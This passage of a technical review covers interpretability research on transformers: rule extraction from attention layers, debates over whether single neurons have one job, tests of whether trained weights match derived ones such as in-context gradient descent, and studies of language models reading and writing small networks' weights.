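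$$a_{t,i} \propto \exp\left(\sum_{q,k} f_q(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, \text{attn}(q,k)\right)$$

Friedman and colleagues read three kinds of rules from these formulas.

**Skip-gram rules** apply when a feature receives attention and has a positive value score. For example, one output feature in the first layer responds to "then" when "If" occurred earlier, whatever came in between. "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132 with "then".

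**Absence rules** apply when a feature attracts attention but has a negative value score, which suppresses the output feature. Another first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" is also present:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

"Twitter" reduces the output feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://", and has almost no direct effect on it. Suppose "://" gets 80% of the attention without "twitter", but only 35% when "twitter" is present and gets 50%. If both features have an activation of 1 and nothing else contributes, the sum falls from 0.095 to 0.038, and the negative value score of "twitter" accounts for only 0.0035 of the fall. Someone who only looked at texts that activate the output feature would probably not notice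 this exception.

**Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples, including a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. An attention head can count by dividing its attention between the repeated word and the first token of the text. If the exponentiated score is 1 for each "games" and 3 for the first token, then $n$ occurrences get a share of $n/(n+3)$, which is 25% for one, 40% for two and 50% for three.

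### How common absence rules are

The paper's figures for absence rules count different things. According to the abstract, over a fourth of first-layer features have such rules, while the introduction gives over a third. A share somewhat above a third would fit both. The main results report that a majority of features have one, which seems to refer to all layers together. According to the appendix, absence rules become more common in later layers. The 5–25% figure is the share of texts matching a feature's skip-gram rule that also contain the feature that suppresses it.

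The share of output features with an absence rule is probably less informative than it looks. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the best pair of input features and checked whether any other input feature attracted more attention and had a negative value score. With 24,576 candidates, one could easily meet both conditions by chance, and even a value score of −0.007 counts as negative. Repeating this check with shuffled weights would show how many absence rules to expect by chance.

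There is better evidence that some of the rules work as described. The output feature had lower activations on average in texts that contained the suppressing feature. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues also added the suppressing word to the start of matching texts up to four times, and the output feature became weaker with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, though, so this effect should be compared with the effect of adding unrelated words.

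### Choosing and testing the rules

There are about 600 million possible pairs of input features for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues first kept the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They then ranked these in two ways:

- **By weight**, multiplying the pair's attention score by its value score.
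- **By gradient**, measuring on a small set of texts how much the output feature changes when the pair's attention score changes slightly.

Ranking by weight uses no texts, so it can give high scores to pairs that rarely occur. For the "If ... then" feature, the high-scoring pairs also include "Both" followed by the word fragment "én". Ranking by gradient gives high scores to pairs that matter in the texts used, so the result depends on those texts. It also can't recover a pair that the first step dropped. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to the previous word and responds if it is an adjective. The attention then depends on the word's position and the value on its meaning, so no single input feature needs to score highly on both.

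In the test, the skip-gram rules predicted that an output feature would be active whenever at least one of its selected pairs was present. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the rules predict. Both methods gave a fairly good approximation, which improved with more rules. Ranking by gradient reached higher recall with fewer rules, but had lower precision. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because rules that never predicted an active feature automatically got a precision of 1.

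Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. If each of the 2,048 features in each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads needed 100 rules, there would be about 29 million rules, while the attention layers have about 28 million weights. The real number of rules could be lower, because some features may never be active. A person can read the rules for one feature, but the complete list would not be a simpler description of the attention layers.

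The rules were less accurate in later layers, and the method needed more of them. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds to a token or a position, so the rules are easy to state. Later features depend on earlier layers, including the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and the method extracts no rules for the feed-forward layers. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may also be a poor choice of units for the later layers.

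The test set makes all of these results look better than they would on ordinary text. For each output feature, the positive examples were the texts that activated it most, and the negative examples were random texts where its activation was zero. (The main text gives 100 of each and the appendix 150.) The test set included no weak activations, and the negative examples rarely resembled the positive ones. For the "If ... then" feature, few random positions would contain "then", so a rule that ignores "If" and responds to every "then" could get a high score.

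Testing on equal numbers of positive and negative examples also inflates the precision. Suppose a set of rules matches 95% of the active cases and 5% of the inactive ones. Its precision is 95% in a balanced test, but if the feature is active at one token in 1,000, its precision on ordinary text is about 2%, because false alarms far outnumber correct matches. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision and suggest including a range of activations. Adding negative examples that share their current word with the positive examples would also help, since it would test whether the earlier word matters.

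### Whether single neurons have one main job

In language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in a feed-forward layer. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because most researchers had come to believe that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Even a correct rule for such a neuron will be a long list that nobody can summarise.

Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but it studied an older model with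 weaker tools.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. In one of the essay's examples, a neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy" during further training, and later "do it yourself". This may count as one job that grew, but a rule about the letters "iy" would miss "do it yourself". A neuron can therefore have one job by Cammarata's standard and still need several rules.

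According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

In a more systematic follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. They found that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, though some mix unrelated roles. They also had AI agents describe each neuron, then tested how well another model could use the description to predict when the neuron would be active. That model distinguished texts that activate the neuron from random texts with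 95% accuracy. This test has the same weakness as Friedman and colleagues' test set, since random texts are easy to rule out.

Two of their other results are more convincing. Using only the descriptions, they could write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They also switched off neurons and then replaced the strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and these seem to matter most, since setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. That fits the old assumption that a unit is mostly off, but active neurons still vary in strength.

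The old methods would not work directly on neurons in the Qwen models, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through another function. An input can raise or lower the product depending on the other inputs, so SUBSET could not check each input in just one direction.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the model's signal instead of what activates them. In work at Anthropic, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

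Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. The "then" part of its rule can therefore be simple, in this case "add John". The "if" part, which SUBSET and M-of-N extract, is less simple because here it has to cover both password cracking and the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the rule for one neuron will seldom explain an answer.

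The number of neurons involved may be a bigger obstacle than what each one means. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study didn't test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

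## Comparing learned weights with weights derived in advance

Rule extraction starts with a trained network and looks for a rule that fits it. A stricter test starts with a procedure. Researchers derive the weights that would carry it out, then train a network on the task and check whether it learns those weights. Because they predict individual weights before training, they have less room to choose a rule afterwards because it fits. However, this test requires them to derive the weights, which they have so far done only for small, simplified networks.

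### One step of gradient descent

The best-known case concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that transformers do this by gradient descent, the standard training method, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the model's error. If so, a network reading a prompt does the equivalent of training a small model on the prompt's examples.

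They tested the idea on linear regression. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y = w \cdot x$, with a new $w$ for every prompt, and then an input $x_{\text{test}}$ without its answer. If a model starts at $w = 0$ and takes one step with learning rate $\eta$ to reduce its squared error on the pairs, it arrives at $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. Its prediction is then

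$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

This is almost the attention formula, with $x_{\text{test}}$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values. The main difference is the softmax, so von Oswald and colleagues removed it, which gives what researchers call linear attention. Each position in their prompts holds a list with $x$ first and $y$ last. The query and key matrices have to copy $x$ and drop $y$, and the value matrix has to do the opposite. Leaving out a minus sign that the network reverses at the end, the products are

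$$W_Q W_K^T = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V W_O = \frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the test input is 3 and the learning rate is 0.2. Gradient descent moves $w$ from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1 and predicts 3. The attention layer computes scores of 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, computes the sum 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies it by 0.1, which also gives 3. The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway. A learning rate of 0.4 would have given 6, but the layer has to use the same rate for every prompt.

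von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer from small random weights on prompts with ten examples of ten inputs each. For the constructed layer, they searched for the learning rate with the lowest error. On 10,000 new prompts the two layers gave almost the same predictions, and the predictions responded to changes in $x_{\text{test}}$ in almost the same way.

They compared the weights using the two products rather than the separate matrices. A factor can still move from one product to the other without changing the output, so they divided the trained query–key product by its average diagonal entry and multiplied the other product by the same number. They describe the resemblance between the trained and constructed products after this correction as perfect, though they show it in plots and don't give a number. They also averaged the trained and constructed products, and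 the resulting layer had the same error as both, which would be unlikely if the two worked differently.

The correction can't have produced the match in weights, because it has one adjustable number and the two products have 242 entries. But only 121 of these entries can affect a one-layer network's prediction. The others should stay near their small starting values whatever the layer learns, so their agreement with the zeros in the construction is not evidence.

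### Plain gradient descent as a special case

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best possible weights for one layer of linear attention. They turn out to perform a preconditioned step, which means that the step size differs between directions. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$, and the prompt has $n$ examples, the layer should multiply the gradient in that direction by

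$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For two inputs with variances of 4 and 1 and a prompt of ten examples, the multipliers are 1/(4.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.20 and 1/(1.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.63. If both variances are 1, both multipliers are 0.77, and the step is plain gradient descent. The inputs in von Oswald and colleagues' main experiment all had the same variance. Someone who repeated it with inputs of different variances would find unequal numbers on the diagonal and could wrongly conclude that the layer does nothing like gradient descent.

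The theorem describes the best weights but doesn't show that training finds them. Ahn and colleagues cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that it does. These results also make the original match less surprising, because a single layer of linear attention can compute only a narrow range of functions, and the most accurate one on these prompts is a gradient step.

A looser description would be much easier to match. Ahn and colleagues show that if any other matrix replaces $I$ in the construction, the layer still performs a step of preconditioned gradient descent, even if the preconditioning is badly chosen. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*: for any given query, the output of any attention head equals one gradient step on some error function, whatever the head's weights are. Showing that a head's output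 can be written as a gradient step is therefore not evidence of anything. The test in the one-layer case was strict because the error function and nearly all of the weights were fixed beforehand.

The predictions are less strict for networks with more layers. A trained network that applied the same layer twice did better than two steps of gradient descent. To match it, von Oswald and colleagues modified gradient descent to also transform the inputs at each step, which added one number to tune. They called the modified rule GD++. For a network with five different layers, they tuned ten numbers. The outputs then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights worked for only some of the training runs. The evidence for the five-layer network therefore comes mostly from its outputs, which were compared with a rule the researchers had adjusted after seeing how the network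 behaved.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix and worked out the algorithm from the weights. After pruning to one head per layer, the two weight products were nearly diagonal, with three different numbers in each layer. An update rule built from these numbers reproduced the signals after each layer with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005. When the missing block is a single number, the rule is the same as GD++.

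### Whether pretrained language models do this

All of these networks were trained on the task they were tested on. Language models learn from ordinary text, and in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue that the construction doesn't fit these models. They also write that nobody has provided a way to reach the constructed weights by training. This is true of language models but doesn't account for the one-layer result.

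Their first objection is that the constructed weights contain too many zeros. If $x$ and $y$ were each as long as a token's vector in LLaMA-7B, an open language model, the constructed key matrix would have 4,096 ones among 67 million entries, so more than 99.99% of it would be zeros. LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse, even when weights close to zero count as zeros.

This rules out the literal construction but not an equivalent one. Rotating the queries and keys together fills in the zeros of the separate matrices and leaves their product unchanged. The product can also lose its zeros if the model spreads $x$ and $y$ over all its coordinates instead of storing them in separate ones. A better test would look for properties of the product that stay the same under both changes.

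The second objection is that the weights keep changing during training. Shen and colleagues examined saved copies of GPT-J, another open model, from part of its training. Its ability to classify news articles from examples in the prompt stayed about the same while its weights changed, so the ability doesn't depend on one exact set of weights. But the measurement averages over all the key, query and value matrices, and some of the change may make no difference to what the model computes.

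The order of the examples is a bigger problem for the hypothesis. The gradient step above adds up the examples, so their order can't affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. They varied less when the team instead trained the model on the examples, even using training methods that are sensitive to order. LLaMA's in-context learning therefore can't be exactly the step that von Oswald and colleagues constructed, though it could still include something similar.

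Shen and colleagues also trained LLaMA on the examples by gradient descent and found that its outputs clearly differed from those it gave when the examples were in the prompt. Training on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy on the news task, and training on 512 reached 69%. This is weaker evidence, because the hypothesis concerns a small model inside the network, not the network's own weights. The team also trained only one layer's value matrix, as a guess at the inner model, and again found a gap, but they couldn't test every possible part of the network.

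The claim that attention learns to perform gradient descent still holds for one attention layer without softmax, trained on random linear-regression prompts whose inputs all have the same variance. Up to rescaling, this layer learns weights that perform one step of gradient descent from zero, with a learning rate suited to its training prompts. If the variances differ, the best step is preconditioned. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence in real language models an open hypothesis, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their own results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

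Two later papers extend the claim. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) finds that the outputs and trained weights of a softmax layer approach those of a linear one as prompts get longer, so removing the softmax may matter little when there are many examples. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that a linear-attention network that writes out intermediate results can learn to take several steps of gradient descent, and that what it learns carries over, within limits, to inputs with different variances.

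However, according to *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), transformers solve regression prompts like those in training almost perfectly but fail abruptly on moderately different ones, where classical methods such as least squares would still be exact. This is evidence against the idea that transformers learn a general regression method. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they learn to apply a fixed gradient step, because a learning rate tuned for one range of inputs also fails outside it, as von Oswald and colleagues found.

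*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs weights that output the least-squares answer directly rather than performing gradient descent. It calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". But its own trained networks don't closely match its construction either. In one run, the network may have skipped a division that the construction requires.

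### Weights predicted from word counts

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) predicted the weights of networks that learn from ordinary text. They calculated what the first steps of training would do, rather than choosing a procedure. Their network has attention layers with softmax but no feed-forward layers. Each of its main weight matrices has one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary, so each entry links two words.

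Suppose all the weights start at zero, so that the network gives every word the same probability. The first training step changes only the output matrix, which turns the network's signals into predictions, because the other weights have no effect while that matrix is zero. The value matrices start to change at the second step and the attention matrices (the query–key products) at the third. Im and colleagues kept the largest part of each change, the leading term, and proved a limit on the size of the rest. The leading terms are combinations of three tables of word statistics, which they call basis functions:

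| Basis function | The entry for two words is large if | Examples from children's stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bigram mapping | The second often comes directly after the first | "red" with "ball" and "truck" |
| Interchangeability mapping | The same words tend to come before both | "happy" with "sad" and "excited" |
| Context mapping | One often appears anywhere earlier in a text that leads up to the other | "fish" with "pond" and "lake" |

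The bigram entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of all words that are $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ comes next after $i$, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If "red" makes up 0.1% of a text with 3,000 different words, and "ball" follows it 10% of the time, the entry is 0.001 × 0.1 − 0.001/3,000, or about 0.0001. The interchangeability mapping is $\bar{B}^T\bar{B}$, apart from which the only new ingredient is the context mapping $\bar{\Phi}$. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the predicted output matrix is $s\eta\bar{B}$ and the predicted value matrix is $\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\eta^2\,\bar{\Phi}^T\bar{B}^T$. The attention matrix combines all three mappings, and its predicted size is proportional to $\eta^4$.

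Im and colleagues compared predicted and learned weights in a three-layer network with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, trained on computer-generated children's stories. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of weights are exactly proportional. With a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data (epochs). With a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100.

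For this network, the proof covers at most $1/(36\eta)$ steps, which is five at the lower learning rate and less than one at the higher rate. Training for 100 epochs took 3,200 steps, at 32 steps per epoch. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the long-lasting agreement, which is an experimental finding. The 0.998 also describes an early stage of training, since 100 epochs at the lower rate take the network roughly as far as ten at the higher rate.

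Even the longer run ended early by ordinary standards. The loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. A similarity of 0.7 means the predicted pattern accounts for about half of the squared size of the weights. With nine million entries per matrix, unrelated weights would have a similarity close to zero. But common words have the largest entries, so some of the match may come from word frequencies alone. Recomputing the predictions from text with its words shuffled would show how much.

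Weights that matched the predicted pattern also weren't always important to the network. Im and colleagues removed the pattern from one matrix at a time at the end of the longer run. Removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss from 5.349 to at most 5.361. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from the output matrix raised it to 8.29, which is worse than guessing. The theory predicts this order, because the attention matrices receive the smallest updates, but the attention weights' close match explains very little of what this network does.

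The comparison is less direct for Pythia-1.4B, the largest model in the study. It has several heads per layer, feed-forward layers and matrices of a different shape, so its weights can't be compared with the predictions entry by entry. Im and colleagues instead ran each token through the model by itself, used the resulting signals to work out how the layers relate pairs of tokens, and compared the patterns of correlation with the predicted ones. The agreement was strong in almost every layer early in training, but later faded, starting with the earlier layers. The abstract's claim that the predictions "closely match the learned weights" of real language models is too strong for this evidence, which concerns correlations derived from the weights and signals.

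### Heads in a different order

A derivation can also correctly predict which parts a network will learn but misplace them. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track how deeply brackets in a string were nested and whether each closing bracket matched an opening one. A hand-written specification assigned depth counting to the first head of the first layer and bracket-type matching to the second. In the trained network, the third head counted depth and the first matched types.

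Heads have no fixed order, so if a specification assigns two roles to particular heads in a layer of four, there is only a 1 in 12 chance that both assignments are right. A head-by-head comparison of weights would have paired the trained type-matching head with the specified depth counter, and the whole specification would have seemed wrong. McCann instead identified the depth counter from its weights. Its query–key product was small, so it spread its attention almost evenly, and its value–output product was large, as expected of a head that counts.

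von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer network avoided this problem because it had a single head, and its prompts fixed which coordinates held $x$ and $y$. Im and colleagues' three-layer network had one attention matrix per layer, with rows and columns that corresponded to known words.

Even with its heads reordered, McCann's specification wouldn't have fully matched the trained network, because it used three heads and 15 neurons, while the trained network used all eight heads to some extent and all 256 neurons in each layer. McCann replaced the specification with the trained network itself, labelled with the role of each part, and notes that the weights then match trivially.

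McCann's more informative test compared this network with four others, which shared its input and output weights but learned the rest from different random starts. Three of the four passed McCann's test for matching outputs, but none had matching weights, even after a search over head orders, rotations and rescalings. The mean squared difference in the worst-matching matrix was between 0.26 and 0.30 for each network, against a limit of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance.

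## Language models that read weights

In all of these comparisons, people read the weights themselves and had to know what to look for. In November 2026, several groups gave a network's weights to a language model and asked it what the network does. A language model can suggest a rule within minutes, but its answer may come from training data about popular games and datasets rather than from the weights.

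This work started with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026). They printed the weights of small networks as text and gave them to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They reported that Astra "can tell what a network was trained to do" from the raw weights, and that it could repair networks and write new ones without training. They call this weight-space programming.

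The best-known test of such language models used four networks that had learned by trial and error to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid. In each prompt, Astra was given one network's 17,253 weights and had to name the game that network played, without a list of candidates. Astra couldn't run code or the network, but it named all four games correctly.

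Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the team for releasing complete logs but points out that four correct answers are not many. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at the Alan Turing Institute and reported the results in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They showed each network three times to Astra and three times to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and each model was right 12 times out of 12. When they shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on how the weights were arranged and weren't guesses from the rest of the prompt.

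Repeated runs matter a lot for weaker models. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the networks to an open model running on a laptop, and it recognised all three games. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each of the four networks, and it was right in 50 of 132 runs (38%), compared with 17 of 116 runs (15%) on shuffled weights. The model did get some information from the weights, but less than Willison's three successes suggest.

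### What a heatmap already shows

Shuffling destroys every pattern in a matrix, so this control can't show which pattern the models used. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, found a likely one with three lines of code. Each of the 100 grid cells has five inputs, which record things like whether the cell contains the player, a moving object or a reward. The prompt labels these inputs. Each input has 32 weights, one for each unit in the first layer, so the first layer holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights. Goedecke computed the overall size of each input's weights,

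$$s_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{32} w_{ij}^2}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$, and coloured the grid cells accordingly. In the player's map for Breakout, the large values lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. For Pong they form a column, and for Pac-Man they trace the corridors of the maze.

Training produces these maps because of how gradient descent changes a first-layer weight:

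$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, \delta_i\, x_j$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $x_j$ is the input, and $\delta_i$ is how fast the error changes with unit $i$'s sum. The paddle in Breakout never leaves the bottom row, so the player's input is 0 in every cell above that row, and the weights on those inputs keep their small starting values. Suppose the starting weights are about 0.05 in size and those that training changes grow to about 0.3. Then $s_j$ is about 0.28 for cells the paddle never visits and 1.7 for cells it does. The map therefore mostly shows where things appeared during training, and we can learn little from it about how the network responds to them.

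Goedecke thinks most people would recognise at least three of the four games from the maps, though one commenter on the post disagreed. Astra also had to estimate the sizes without a calculator, which Goedecke finds neat but not a sign of superhuman research ability. The heatmap serves the same purpose here as the fixed-offset rule did for BERT's attention heads. Unless a language model's description goes beyond what the map shows, it is evidence only that the model can read the layout.

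### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues tested this by training networks on three more games, with the same grid and the same kinds of input:

- **Whac-A-Mole.** Moles pop up in nine holes. The player walks to a mole and hits it with the action that normally does nothing. Hitting a bad mole ends the game.
- **Asteroid.** The player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship on the bottom row, which fires at it.
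- **Shooter.** The player can't leave the middle row. "Up" and "down" fire at targets above and below, and a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player.

They asked Astra about each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed | Name it gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a square, some of them dangerous | The player hits moles instead of stepping on them | Whac-A-Mole (3 of 3) |
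| Asteroid | A moving target on the bottom row, with moving hazards on the way | The ship fires the hazards | Frogger (3 of 3) |
| Shooter | The player stays on the middle row | Missed shots wrap around; in two runs, also that "up" and "down" fire | Similar to Asterix (2 of 3), a shooting gallery (1 of 3) |

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, trained much less, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt, so it wasn't just guessing the layout from a familiar name.

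The mistake about hitting moles is more serious than the one about where the hazards come from. A network that only has to dodge hazards may not store their origin anywhere, but hitting moles is something the network itself does. Astra concluded from the hitting action's bias, the lowest of all the actions, that the player avoids hitting. But a low bias only means that the network needs strong input before it chooses the action, which is expected when the action is useful only at a mole.

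Astra did best in one of the shooter runs. It found that "up" and "down" had strong, specialised weights even though the player never leaves its row, and inferred with 64% confidence that these actions fire at something. This inference goes beyond the layout, but Astra made it in only one of three runs.

### Networks that a language model wrote

Language models do far better on networks that a language model has written. Astra can write the weights of a working network for Breakout in a single reply when given the game's rules and source code. Takehi and colleagues reported a score of 517 for one such network, and Goworek and colleagues got 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts.

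Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate one of Astra's networks back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According to both, two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there; nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

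The weights of the written network look very different from those of a network trained on the same game:

| | Written by Astra | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in use | 815 of 20,486 (4%) | Nearly all |
| Median size | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest | 1,000 | Below 9 |

The units that choose the move have weights in the hundreds, so they are always fully on or off, as the old rule-extraction methods required. The models also decompiled two weaker written networks, which scored 14 and 1, into programs that reproduced the networks' flaws. So the models were reading the weights, not just writing down a sensible way to play Breakout.

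This success doesn't carry over to trained networks. Astra planned a short program before setting any weights, so there was a short program to recover. Training doesn't start from a plan, and it spreads what the network learns over nearly all the weights. Maier also argues that writing weights shows that a model can turn a program into weights, but not that it understands the weights that training produces. The direct test would be to decompile a trained Breakout network in the same way and count the matching states.

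Many tasks may not have a short program. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, its networks were right 49.6% of the time on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit reaches 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape reaches 96.7%.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how simple networks written by a language model can be. Opus 5.5 wrote transformers for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, then described each one in at most 200 words. A fresh session rebuilt the networks from the descriptions, and every rebuilt network got all the new examples right. This accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions captured the original networks, because the fresh session also knew the task and could have solved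 it in its own way. The sizes are better evidence, since the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks rebuilt without a description.

### Arithmetic and familiar templates

Two other studies from November tried to distinguish between what a language model calculates from the weights and what it fills in from memory. Both used Opus 5.5.

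Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and asked Opus 5.5 which images they had learned from. The model had no tools, and the prompts named no datasets or classes. Some of its calculations were impressive. The networks keep running estimates of how much their signals vary. These estimates start at 1, and each training step keeps 90% of the old estimate and adds 10% of the new measurement. In networks that Ahmed had stopped after three steps, Opus 5.5 found estimates near 0.729, which is $0.9^3$, and correctly inferred that training had lasted about three steps.

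It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of small photos in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the rest for animals, and the weights of the last layer separate these two groups. Ahmed then made two altered copies of one network, one with its outputs renumbered, which moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7, and one with its weights shuffled.

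| Network | Accuracy | Answer | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs renumbered | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| Weights shuffled | 7.8% | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45% |

With the renumbered outputs, Opus 5.5 correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 but still used the standard names, so it mistook the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. This control is more informative than shuffling because the renumbered network works as well as the original, and only the order of names that Opus 5.5 remembers is wrong.

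Opus 5.5 made the same kind of mistake with an unfamiliar dataset. The network it examined classified satellite images into six types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 found a feature that responds to green and correctly linked it to output 4, which stands for trees. But it had assigned 70% confidence to the images showing animals, so it labeled the output "frog".

Ahmed concludes that the model combines local arithmetic with templates from familiar datasets, and finds no sign that it follows signals through the whole network. The evidence is limited because most tests were run only once and the prompt for the renumbered network encouraged the model to name a well-known dataset. Ahmed also concedes that it may be impossible for anyone to trace 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply.

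Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used networks that played Atari games from the 128 bytes of the console's memory. These bytes don't form a grid, so there is no board layout to recognise. Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway and four times out of five for Breakout, but never for Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to memory addresses it recalled from published lists. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but recalled no list that fitted them.

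A network's shape can also suggest an answer. Kundu added unused inputs and actions to four networks for simple control tasks so that their shape wouldn't identify the task. The new shape happened to match that of LunarLander, a popular benchmark, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu used a different shape, 21 of 28 answers named another benchmark with that shape.

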